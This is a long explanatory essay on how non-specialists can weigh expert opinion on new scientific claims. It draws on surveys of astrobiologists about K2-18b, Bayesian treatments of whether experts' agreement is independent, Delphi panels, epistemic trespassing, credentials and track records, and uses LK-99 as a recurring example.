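| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly disagree | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Disagree | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Agree | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Strongly agree | 0.4% | 2.1% |

The six critics' comments in *Nature* were therefore closer to the field's opinion of K2-18b than the mild comments from the London centre. Readers could not have told from the quotations that more than a quarter of astrobiologists would choose "neutral", or that Cheyava Falls would get a much warmer reception than K2-18b.

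The team also converted the answers into an average probability, counting "strongly disagree" as 5 per cent, "neutral" as 50 and "strongly agree" as 95. This gave 28 per cent for K2-18b and 41 per cent for Cheyava Falls. These figures are doubtful as estimates of what astrobiologists believe, so it would be a mistake to report that they saw a 28 per cent chance of life on K2-18b. Half of that figure comes from the neutral votes, which all four conversion schemes the team tried count as 50 per cent. If the neutral voters had no opinion and we leave them out, the averages fall to about 20 and 35 per cent, though Cheyava Falls still has the higher one.

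Voting on K2-18b closed on 6 May 2025, but the results did not appear in *Nature Astronomy* until June 2026, long after public interest had moved on. Vickers told *Science* that the centre could poll scientists on a claim in the news in as little as two days (*Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?*, 2026). This would help outsiders only if the results also came out that quickly. The team plans to repeat both surveys in 2028 to see how opinion has changed.

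### All scientists or the relevant few

John Cook, a psychology researcher at the University of Melbourne, told *Science* that surveying too many kinds of scientist can undermine the result. Agreement about climate change, for example, is higher among climate scientists than among Earth scientists in general. Vickers replied that a narrow pool may be biased and may miss minority views that later become mainstream. He notes elsewhere that from the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. Whoever picks a narrow pool can also influence the answer. Someone who wanted to report very high agreement on climate change could survey only people who wrote reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

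Both have a point, and much depends on how familiar the question is. Physicists did as well as anyone on the cause of Covid because every scientist had heard the answer many times. Of 534 scientists from other fields, 88.4 per cent agreed that extraterrestrial life exists, almost the same share as among astrobiologists. But most scientists are novices on a week-old claim about a faint signal in a telescope's data, and their votes would mostly reflect what they had read in the news.

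Even astrobiologists may be too broad a group to survey about K2-18b. The survey team found them through three astrobiology journals and one astrobiology conference, but the K2-18b paper appeared in an astronomy journal. Some of the people best able to judge the signal may never have received the survey, and many who did study microbes or rocks. It is hard to decide who counts as a relevant expert. Asking people whether they agree with a single statement also can't show why they disagreed. Someone might reject the K2-18b claim because the signal was too weak, or accept the signal and doubt that it meant life.

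The size of the relevant group also matters when campaigners publish lists of dissenters. The Discovery Institute, an American organisation that opposes the theory of evolution, has collected more than 1,000 signatures from scientists, including mathematicians, surgeons and civil engineers. Vickers and colleagues point out that the world has at least 10 million scientists by this broad definition, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99 per cent agreement. Agreement could be lower, since many scientists who share the list's view may not have signed it. Five hundred dissenters from a small group of relevant specialists would matter more, and Vickers and colleagues say such a result should be welcomed.

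### What silence means

Most specialists never comment on a new claim in public. Some may think it too weak to bother with, others may not have read the paper, and many would comment if a journalist called. Their silence is evidence about the claim only if specialists who believe it and specialists who doubt it keep quiet at different rates, and an outsider usually can't know whether they do.

A neutral vote raises the same difficulty. It may mean that the scientist thinks the chances are about even, has no opinion or prefers not to speculate. Vickers notes that people who vote neutral can't turn out to be wrong. He quotes the geophysicist Edward Bullard, who wrote in 1975 that in the continental drift debate it was more prudent to "wait in statesmanlike ambiguity for more data". If we ignore the neutral votes, agreement among astrobiologists that extraterrestrial life exists rises from 86.6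 to 97.8 per cent. Vickers recommends publishing both figures.

Scientists who ignore a survey are a bigger problem, because they were the majority in every survey described here. People who answer late may resemble those who never answer, and in two surveys the late voters agreed less often. Halfway through the Covid survey, 95.2 per cent of the 4,505 voters so far had agreed. The final figure of 93.2 per cent implies that only about 89 per cent of later voters did. In the 2024 survey of astrobiologists, agreement fell from 89.7 per cent after two days to 86.5 per cent at the end. If late voters do resemble non-responders, the published figures slightly overstate agreement, but this is only a guess, since nobody has polled the people who didn't reply.

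Even the London centre's declarations of interest show the problem. Burgess declared that he worked at the same university as the lead author but did not know him. Kargel and Clements had not replied to the centre's request, so they may have had nothing to declare or may have missed the email.

### Counting published papers

Other researchers usually comment on a finding before they publish papers about it. By 30 May 2025, six weeks after the K2-18b announcement, at least two teams had re-analysed the data, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Does atmospheric chemistry suggest there's life on another planet?* (2025). Jake Taylor argued that a straight line fitted the spectrum adequately, which would mean there was no significant signal to explain. Rafael Luque's team could fit the data without either gas, and estimated that settling the matter would require observing about 25 more passes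 of the planet in front of its star.

These papers are worth more than quotations, because their authors had worked through the data. But their two-to-one split is not a reliable measure of opinion in the field. A researcher who accepts a new result has little reason to write a paper saying so, while one who finds a mistake has a strong reason, so early papers may make a field look more hostile than it is. Vickers and colleagues point out two other limits of counting papers. The literature may not address the exact claim an outsider cares about, and a count includes papers from several years, so it may miss a later change in opinion.

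Counting papers works better for an old question that thousands of them address. In the best-known example, published in 2013, Cook and colleagues went through the abstracts of almost 12,000 papers on climate change. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans were causing global warming, and 97 per cent of the rest said that they were. The 97 per cent figure therefore leaves out most of the papers. Leaving them out seems reasonable here, since authors rarely restate what their readers already accept, but it would not be reasonable for a claim that most researchers have ignored.

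### Reviews and formal assessments

In a review, one or more specialists read the existing studies and judge what they show as a whole. Reviews save an outsider a lot of work, but each one gives only its authors' judgement. *How can scientists bring research to use* (2012) describes how a research consortium called HENVINET planned to write a series of reviews, then realised that they would not show whether there was a consensus. It decided to write only an initial review and to ask outside experts how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a probability attached to each number.

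Formal assessments go further than polls. James Ladyman, a philosopher of science at Bristol and a critic of Vickers's project, says that a scientific institution wanting to take a position usually has a subcommittee write a report instead of polling its members. A committee of this kind wrote the US National Academies' report on replication, and the IPCC's reports are the best-known example of such assessments.

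Medical panels often use the Delphi method, in which experts vote on statements over several rounds and can revise them in between. *Prevention and Treatment of Surgical Site Infections in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports on an Italian panel that received summaries of the evidence in February 2025. After a discussion, the panel drafted 12 statements and anonymously rated them from 1 to 9. A statement passed if at least 80 per cent of the panel gave it 7 or more, and all 12 passed after two rounds.

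The members of such a panel have studied the evidence, which few people who answer a ten-second survey will have done. But the organisers choose the members, and discussion can change their views. Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science at Temple University, counts this change in views as a benefit, because the method can bring people to agreement. It also means that 95 per cent agreement at the end may not show what specialists thought before they met.

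The cut-off can also mislead. The panel behind a guideline on physiotherapy for people with spinal cord injuries published an opinion statement only when it reached 75 per cent agreement within three rounds of voting. When there is no statement, readers can't tell whether 74 per cent of the panel favoured a treatment or almost nobody did. *Treatment of pediatric flatfoot* warns that "no consensus" about a procedure does not mean that doctors should avoid it.

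Assessments are also slow. The Italian panel's statements came out in 2026, about a year after its members received the evidence. A panel working at that speed would have started voting on LK-99 long after laboratories had settled the question, because researchers had made pure crystals of it and found that they were insulators less than four weeks after the preprint appeared.

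## How much does expert agreement or scepticism prove?

An outsider has to decide how much specialists' opinions should change their belief in a claim. For a single opinion, it is enough to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, as in the smoke alarm calculation. Several opinions are harder to combine because one specialist may simply have believed another.

### When a second opinion adds evidence

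Goldman works through the case of two apparent experts, X and Y, and a claim H. He writes X(H) for "X believes H". If a novice knows only what X thinks, the strength of that evidence is X's likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)}$$

The vertical bar means "given that", and ¬H means that the claim is false. If the novice learns that X and Y both believe H, the ratio becomes:

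$$\frac{P(X(H)\ \&\ Y(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\ \&\ Y(H)\mid \neg H)}$$

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the one. Applying this rule above and below the line splits the ratio in two:

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ \neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction is X's likelihood ratio again, so everything that Y's agreement adds is in the right-hand fraction.

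Suppose a follower believes whatever his guru believes. When the guru believes H, the follower is certain to believe it too, whether H is true or false. The probability that he agrees is 1 in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and his agreement adds no evidence for H beyond the guru's own belief. Another thousand followers would add none either, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

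The follower doesn't have to be slavish for this to happen. Suppose Y goes along with X 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true, and also 80 per cent of the time when it is false. The fraction is still 1, as it would be if both figures were 40 per cent. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement counts in favour of the claim only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false:

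$$P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ H) > P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ \neg H)$$

In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett describes a student, Chad, who rolls a die before each question in a logic exam. Chad copies the answer of his neighbour Beth, who is good at logic, unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. He will be right more often than not, and he will sometimes disagree with Beth. But anyone who has already seen Beth's answer learns nothing more about the question from Chad's, only whether he rolled a six. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three reliable friends and adopts the majority answer. She may be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds no evidence for someone who already has theirs.

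Y can satisfy Goldman's condition in two ways. Y may reach the belief without relying on X, as when two laboratories run separate experiments. Or Y may start from X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after finding that they fail. In both cases Y had a chance of rejecting the claim even if X had wrongly accepted it. Someone who reposts a video has almost no such chance, but the Indian laboratory that followed the LK-99 recipe had one, and its sample did not superconduct.

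### Three endorsements or one repeated

Suppose, as an invented example, that a surprising claim has a prior probability of 5 per cent, and that specialists endorse 40 per cent of true claims of this kind and 10 per cent of false ones. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17 per cent. A second independent endorsement raises the probability to about 46 per cent, and a third to about 77 per cent.

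The last column of the table covers a case between independence and copying. Each later specialist copies the first specialist half the time and judges alone the other half, and the outsider can't tell which has happened.

| Endorsements | All independent | All copies of the first | Half copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Two | 46% | 17% | 21% |
| Three | 77% | 17% | 25% |

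A second specialist's endorsement loses far more than half of its value as evidence if that specialist copies an earlier endorsement half of the time. If a specialist who judges alone endorses 40 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. Copying an earlier endorsement half of the time raises those rates to 70 and 55 per cent, so the ratio falls to about 1.3. An outsider who knows that specialists talk to one another, but not how much they defer, should therefore be wary of multiplying the likelihood ratios of their endorsements.

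Some methods of combining opinions don't account for people who merely repeat someone else's view. In Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's 1981 model, a person gives weight to everyone whose opinion is better than a random device, and moves towards each of them accordingly. Goldman objects that a follower who only repeats a guru's opinion would deserve as much weight as the guru. Simple averaging with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a novice thinks a claim has a 5 per cent chance of being true, and a guru puts it at 90 per cent. If the novice gives the guru the same weight as himself, he moves to 47.5 per cent. If nine followers then repeat the guru's figure and the novice gives each of them equal weight, he ends up at 82 per cent, although he has learned nothing new about the claim.

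### Can a follower's opinion count?

David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2007), thinks Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt explain his objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. Goldman's argument treats the probabilities as fixed, but they measure how confident the novice should rationally be, and they can change as the novice learns more. If Y defers to X because Y knows that X is an expert on the subject, Y's agreement is a reason for the novice to think better of X, and so to give X's opinion more weight.

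Coady gives the example of a weather forecast. A newcomer hears a forecaster predict a cold day, then finds that sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe the prediction. These people may be good judges of forecasters even if they can't forecast the weather well themselves. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, applies the idea to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their belief in man-made warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust. Alexandra finds this argument persuasive.

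Another invented case shows how Goldman's formula can count agreement from such followers as evidence. A novice thinks X is as likely to be a crank as an expert. An expert would believe 80 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, while a crank would believe half of each. X's endorsement of a claim has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which raises the novice's confidence in it from 5 to 10 per cent. Y knows nothing about the subject but is a good judge of people, and follows X 90 per cent of the time if X is an expert and 10 per cent of the time if X is a crank. When Y agrees with X, the combined ratio is 5.5, which raises the novice's confidence from 5 to 22 per cent.

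Coady is right that someone who takes an opinion entirely from another person can add evidence for it. Goldman's condition is that the second person must be more likely to share the opinion if it is true than if it is false. Someone who can usually recognise cranks meets this condition without looking at the evidence, because an endorsement of a false claim probably came from a crank, whom they would probably have ignored. A guru's followers add no evidence because they would believe him whatever he was like.

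Such followers can add only so much. If the novice were certain that X was an expert, X's endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and would raise the novice's confidence to 30 per cent. A thousand followers who are good judges of character could bring it close to 30 per cent but no higher, because they can vouch for X but can't strengthen X's evidence.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, goes further than Coady. She argues that a specialist who relies entirely on a colleague still adds support for the colleague's view if she considers whether the colleague is reliable and watches for signs of error. Barnett replies that this depends on what the outsider already knew. Suppose Chad copies Beth's exam answer only if he has first decided that she is reliable. If their answers match, an outsider who didn't know his decision learns that he trusts Beth, which is a reason to trust her.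 An outsider who already knew this gains no further reason from the match.

On Barnett's account, two opinions are completely dependent if someone who knew one could have predicted the other with certainty. Outsiders can apply this by asking whether they could have guessed each new endorsement in advance. Praise from a team's collaborators is usually predictable.

### Should a novice assume independence?

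Novices rarely know how specialists came to agree. Neil Levy, a philosopher, doubts that they can assess independence at all. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that they could start by assuming it. His proposal was that, without evidence to the contrary, the novice should treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to whether another expert will hold the same opinion, given that the claim is true:

$$P(X(H)\mid Y(H)\ \&\ H) = P(X(H)\mid H)$$

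Pollock used the general principle that it is reasonable to treat a factor as irrelevant until we have some reason to think it matters. If that principle works here, novices can count the experts on each side. They would also need the matching equation for the case in which the claim is false, because a mistake shared by the experts would then make the count misleading.

Goldman argues that novices have reason to doubt that experts in a field reached their views independently. Even if two experts have not influenced each other, they have very often learned from the same person or group. Novices can know this without understanding the subject, so they should not assume independence by default. This seems right, but it does not justify treating a whole field as one voice by default. Goldman allows that scientists who criticise one another's views are probably at least partly independent. He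 thinks siding with the majority may be justified when nearly all the experts agree, but not when the numbers are closer. A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists if they came to outnumber evolutionary scientists.

People's opinions can also be dependent when they have no common teacher. Barnett imagines that Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of others do it by the way the birds strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn thinks one chicken is female and the millions think it is male. An outsider should regard male and female as equally likely, because the millions applied the same test to the same bird and were bound to agree. If Dawn had never looked, the outsider should be 90 per cent confident that the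 chicken was male, whether one person had used the strut method or a million had.

In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "independent": deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. The people who watch the strut may all decide for themselves, but they share a perspective. Research teams that analyse the same telescope data with the same software are in a similar position, since any fault in the data will mislead them all.

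A shared interest can have the same effect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have chosen to study better drugs. But a reader with ten favourable company reports and nothing else should not treat them as ten independent endorsements.

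### When unanimity is suspicious

When experts may share a source of error, more agreement among them can be weaker evidence than less. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this effect in archaeology, law and a test that cryptographers use to find prime numbers. They find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

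The earlier invented numbers can show why. The prior is still 5 per cent, and specialists still endorse 40 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones. There is now also a 1 per cent chance that a shared failure, such as a faulty dataset they all use, makes every specialist endorse the claim whether or not it is true. The probability that the claim is true is then 31 per cent after two endorsements out of two, 26 per cent after three out of three, just under 10 per cent after five out of five, and about 5 per cent, the same as the prior, after ten out of ten. Ten specialists this cautious would almost never all endorse the same claim if they judged it separately, so their agreement almost certainly comes from the shared failure.

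The result depends heavily on how cautious the specialists are. If they endorsed 99 per cent of true claims, all ten would normally endorse a true claim, and the probability would be about 83 per cent. Unanimity that a virus causes Covid-19 is therefore not suspicious, but unanimous enthusiasm for a week-old claim would be, because specialists usually disagree at that stage.

Coady, who gives a qualified defence of relying on how many experts agree, draws on economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another and can see what others chose before them. After a few have made the same choice, later people ignore their own evidence and follow. *When consensus acquits*, which models judges who may have been compromised, points out that the direction of a cascade still depends partly on the truth, since the first people used their own evidence, whereas the verdict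 of a fully compromised bench doesn't depend on the truth at all. So the agreement of a thousand people in a cascade is some evidence, but only about as much as the first few people had.

Disagreement can be evidence for outsiders that specialists are not merely following one another. Finnur Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that experts' agreement on one theory deserves more trust if they disagree about other questions in the same field. His reason is that groups that agree on an unjustified theory probably reach agreement too easily, and so will tend to agree on other questions as well. His formal condition, which resembles Goldman's, is that disagreement on the other questions must be more probable if the agreed theory is justified than if it isn't. The questions must also be related, so physicists' disagreements about God are no reason to trust them about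 physics.

The astrobiologists who answered the Durham surveys don't endorse every hopeful claim in their field. They were divided over the spots on the Martian rock and mostly rejected the claim of life on K2-18b. This is some reason to take their agreement that life exists elsewhere more seriously, although they may all be relying on the same argument, based on the number of habitable places.

In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that a consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence for a layperson than a unanimous one. Scientists have sometimes assumed that the public reasons the other way. In another paper, Dellsén describes a panel of geneticists that reported to the US National Academy of Sciences in 1956 on safe levels of radiation. Its report gave an agreed position on the main questions but left out much of the disagreement about related ones, apparently because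 the panel feared losing authority.

Experts can also keep their agreement informative by reporting their own reading of the evidence. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, uses the example of a doctor asked for a second opinion. She may reasonably let the first doctor's diagnosis influence her private belief, but she helps the patient more by setting it aside and reporting what the symptoms and test results suggest to her. Similarly, a specialist who tells a reporter "I'd trust that group" may be giving an honest and sensible opinion, but it would be more useful to say what the data look like.

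### What a specialist's doubt is worth

Expert doubt is evidence, as endorsement is, but it is weaker the more often specialists doubt claims that turn out to be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists doubt 95 per cent of surprising claims that are false and 60 per cent of those that are true, and endorse the rest. The likelihood ratio of a doubt is then 0.60 divided by 0.95, or about 0.63, which lowers a prior probability of 5 per cent to only about 3 per cent. The ratio for an endorsement is 0.40 divided by 0.05, or 8, which raises the same prior to about 30 per cent.

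A specialist's doubt changes an outsider's estimate so little because the specialist would probably have doubted the claim whether or not it was true. The doubt can still be reasonable. With a 3 per cent chance of being true, the claim is very probably false, but it already was before anyone asked a specialist.

If ten specialists each independently expressed a doubt of this strength, the probability that the claim is true would fall to about 0.05 per cent. But specialists who doubt a claim only because similar claims usually fail are not giving independent doubts. They are all relying on the same history, and an outsider who started at 5 per cent because of that history has already counted it. Further doubts of this kind therefore add little or no evidence.

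Many outsiders, however, haven't taken the earlier failed claims of room-temperature superconductivity into account. Someone who had never heard of them might have started LK-99 at 50 per cent. A specialist's "we've seen this before" is very useful to this person because it supplies a better prior. They should go back and start from the lower figure, because applying the ratio of 0.63 to 50 per cent would give 39 per cent, which is still far too high.

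An objection to a particular measurement can be much stronger evidence. Suppose specialists who read a paper closely find a serious fault in its key measurements in half of false claims but in only 5 per cent of true ones. Finding such a fault has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, so it lowers a 5 per cent probability that the claim is true to about 0.5 per cent. Speller and Grovenor made this kind of objection when they objected that LK-99's magnetisation had not changed along with its resistance, since a true claim would seldom come with such data. Calls for other laboratories to repeat the work do not count against a claim, because a true discovery would attract just as many.

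A specific objection can still be weak. Critics of the LK-99 preprint pointed out typos in particular lines, but typos are fairly common in papers with sound measurements. An objection is stronger when the problem it identifies would be surprising if the claim were true.

A failure to find specific faults is therefore mild evidence for a claim, provided that somebody looked for them. On the numbers above, if a specialist reads the paper closely and finds nothing seriously wrong, an outsider's confidence in the claim should rise from 5 to about 9 per cent, even if the specialist remains doubtful for general reasons. Specialists called by a reporter often have an hour or less with the paper, and finding nothing in that time is weaker evidence.

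The weight of a specific objection also depends less on who makes it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a sprinkler that runs on some nights and makes the pavement slippery. If we know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9 per cent. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, whatever the time of day. Similarly, someone who fully understands an argument has less need to know how eminent its author is.

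Natelson, a physics professor, noticed mismatched scales in the LK-99 preprints. Any reader could have checked the mismatch, so his authority hardly matters on that point. But most readers would need a physicist to tell them whether it was a labelling mistake or a sign that the team had misunderstood its own measurements. Expert authority therefore counts for the parts of an argument that an outsider cannot check.

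### Objections that nobody answers

An outsider who can't judge experts' objections can still see whether they are answered. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, while the other offers none. The novice doesn't know whether the rebuttals are sound, but the best explanation may be that the first expert knows more or uses her knowledge better, which makes her more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice reasons from how the experts argue without having to assess their premises.

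Goldman means something more than skill in debate. A quick, fluent reply may show that an expert has already thought the point through, but lawyers can coach witnesses to sound fluent. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay well for it.

The test has other weaknesses when a claim is new. Raising an objection takes much less time than running the experiment that would answer it, so a team that has said nothing after two days may still be working on a reply. Critics may also raise more objections than anyone could answer, many of them bad, and the novice can't tell which deserve a reply. A reply can also leave a claim possible without supporting it, as when Hyun-Tak Kim blamed LK-99's partial levitation on an imperfect sample.

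Expert scepticism is more useful evidence when an objection is specific, several specialists repeat it, and the claim's authors reply to other points but not to that one. If they had a good answer, they would have strong reason to publish it, so months without a reply to that objection are hard to explain.

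## What are credentials and track records worth?

An outsider who relies on specialists needs a way to tell which ones to trust. Degrees and job titles are the easiest evidence to find. Past results are better, but they are often missing or hard to interpret.

### What a degree certifies

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement among experts. The authorities in a field award a degree to students who have mastered the methods, and know the facts or laws, that those authorities consider fundamental. A doctorate is therefore evidence that its holder agrees with their teachers about the basics, and it indicates expertise only to the extent that the teachers are competent. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful, although their profession put great weight on credentials.

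Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, ranks the people who might speak about a scientific question, from least to most expert:

1. Laypeople.
2. People with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied science.
3. Scientists with a doctorate in another field.
4. Scientists with a doctorate in another field whose skills bear on the question, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics.
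5. Scientists with a doctorate in the field.
6. Scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field.
7. Scientists whose findings other experts in the field use as the basis for their own research.
8. Leaders of the field, who have advanced theories that won a consensus, opened up major lines of research or developed standard methods.

Each step deserves more weight than the one below it, and the weight rises especially steeply over the top three. Citation counts, major grants, prizes and election to bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences help identify people on the top two steps. Anderson thinks anyone with a high school education and a web browser can place almost any speaker on this list.

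The ranking would have worked fairly well for LK-99. Kaplan, whose tweet drew 30 million views, was on the second step, and Speller and Grovenor, who made the most specific early objection, were professors of materials at Oxford. But it would have given too little weight to Jain, the chemist who recognised the temperature at which copper sulphide changes its structure. As an outsider to superconductivity, he would have been on the fourth step at best. Anyone using the ranking first has to decide which field a question belongs to, and nobody knew that the LK-99 question belonged partly to the chemistry of copper sulphide until Jain and others had largely answered it.

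### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and Peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Vitamin C manufacturers funded his campaign and made fortunes. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses Pauling as an example of an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgement in another where he lacks competence.

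According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser lacks one or both. People can easily trespass without noticing, because answering many questions requires knowledge from several fields. Explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

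Trespassers may defend themselves by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks they can rarely justify any of these claims. The last claim has some experimental support. In a 1941 study, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target, which appeared out of place because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had learned about refraction hit the target in fewer shots than boys who had not. But the same principle governed both tasks, which is much less likely when a chemist turns to treating cancer. Even someone whose skills do carry over may not know the other field's evidence. Ballantyne also cites psychological research to explain why people often believe their skills have transferred when they have not.

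Jain was not trespassing in this sense, because the part of the LK-99 question he answered was about a compound he specialised in. Ballantyne also allows experts to investigate questions outside their field, and objects only when they hold confident opinions about the answers. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, if trespassers have relevant skills and evidence and a good sense of how and to whom to defer. An outsider can sometimes see whether this last condition holds. Novella, the neurologist who wrote about LK-99, based his doubts largely on what specialists had said, whereas Pauling accused specialists of fraud.

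Job titles do not always show who is trespassing, or making judgments outside their expertise. Some philosophers call the physicist William Happer a trespasser because he denies that humans are causing climate change. But climate science relies on physicists as well as many other specialists, as Levy (2024) points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*.

### Good credentials on both sides

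Anderson's ranking helps least in long-running disputes, because campaigners look for people with impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, allied himself with people the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call "merchants of doubt", who knowingly spread false accounts of subjects such as climate change. Opponents of Covid-19 vaccines stress the credentials of Robert Malone, who describes himself as the inventor of mRNA technology. Levy notes that campaigners also set up their own institutions and award their own prizes, which makes the top two steps easier to imitate.

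A single eminent dissenter is weak evidence, because there are so many scientists that some eminent ones will probably reject any given consensus, and the public is especially likely to hear from them. Credentials are more useful for checking what most people at the highest levels of expertise think. Anderson recommends accepting a consensus of trustworthy experts even if a handful of scientists dissent, and suspending judgement if no consensus exists.

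Anderson also suggests checking whether speakers are honest and whether they answer their critics. Signs of dishonesty include faking data, cherry-picking figures, quoting opponents out of context and repeatedly citing research that does not support the claim. Speakers are avoiding criticism if they refuse to share data for no good reason, promote an idea in the press before putting it to experts, or repeat a claim without responding after others refute it. In her example, someone says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first speaker repeats the claim. Even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the first speaker has not responded to the evidence.

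This test is easy to pass. If the first speaker had falsely replied that two of the animals on the list were reptiles, Anderson accepts that the reply would have had the form of a rational answer. The rule about going to the press first is also less useful now that researchers routinely post preprints, which reporters and reviewers can read at the same time.

### Experts without certificates, and fluent outsiders

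Some people know a subject well without having a credential in it. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, call them experience-based experts. Their main example comes from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, England, who dealt with government scientists after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills. The farmers knew things about sheep and the local land that the scientists needed. Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" because a layperson is by definition not an expert and because such knowledge belongs to small specialist groups, not the general public.

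They also think that sometimes only a very small group can judge a scientific controversy. They call the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute its core-set, which is often only about a dozen people or half a dozen research groups. On this view, most people with a doctorate in a field are outsiders to many of its disputes, although they are better placed than the public to follow them.

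Other people can discuss a field expertly without contributing to it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this ability interactional expertise and explain that people acquire it by talking with practitioners over a long time. Collins, a sociologist, began a long immersion among gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, so the greater length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the larger machine would run in a different configuration, which might produce noise the prototype had never shown. Barish agreed that it might, but expected any such noise to be an engineering problem rather than one of fundamental physics.

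After nearly a decade of this immersion, Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test where judges compared written answers, much like Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. *Expertise revisited I* also lists the test's limits: the organisers banned mathematical questions, avoided personal ones and edited the answers to hide differences of style.

People with interactional expertise, among whom Collins and Evans include high-level journalists, are good guides to what specialists think, but that expertise does not make them a second source of evidence. Collins took his case against Barish from a disaffected LIGO scientist, Bob Spero, so an outsider who had already heard Spero would have learned little more from Collins. When Collins later tried to work out principles of data analysis himself, he ended up disagreeing with the physicists, and he now calls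 the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. The same paper warns that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they don't.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be an outsider's best evidence, because anyone can check a forecast, such as the eclipse prediction in his example, once the day arrives. Successes are especially persuasive when there were many possible answers. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, but a doctor who picks out an effective drug from tens of thousands, or engineers who land a spacecraft on the Moon, almost certainly did not do it by guessing.

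Outsiders rarely have such a record for the experts they want to compare. Goldman's example is a juror who can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Levy adds that a public record can still be hard to interpret. A driver can see that new brake pads work, for example, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similar problems affect much larger questions, such as how the 2008 recession affected death rates. Researchers have linked it to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but there is also evidence that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. If specialists can't agree on what happened, an outsider can't easily score their forecasts.

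Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer model to show that records can mislead even if they are complete, accurate and public. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six values from 0 to 100 per cent. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their opinion, some with more random error than others. They then combine this opinion with the average opinion of the colleagues whose predictions have been most accurate so far. Some consult only the top 5 per cent, and others up to half the group.

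For comparison, Huang ran a version in which the scientists judged one another's records but formed opinions only from their own tosses. On average across 600 runs of 100 rounds, the scientists who listened to the best performers became less accurate than those who worked alone. The most sought-after scientists were also much less reliably the most accurate.

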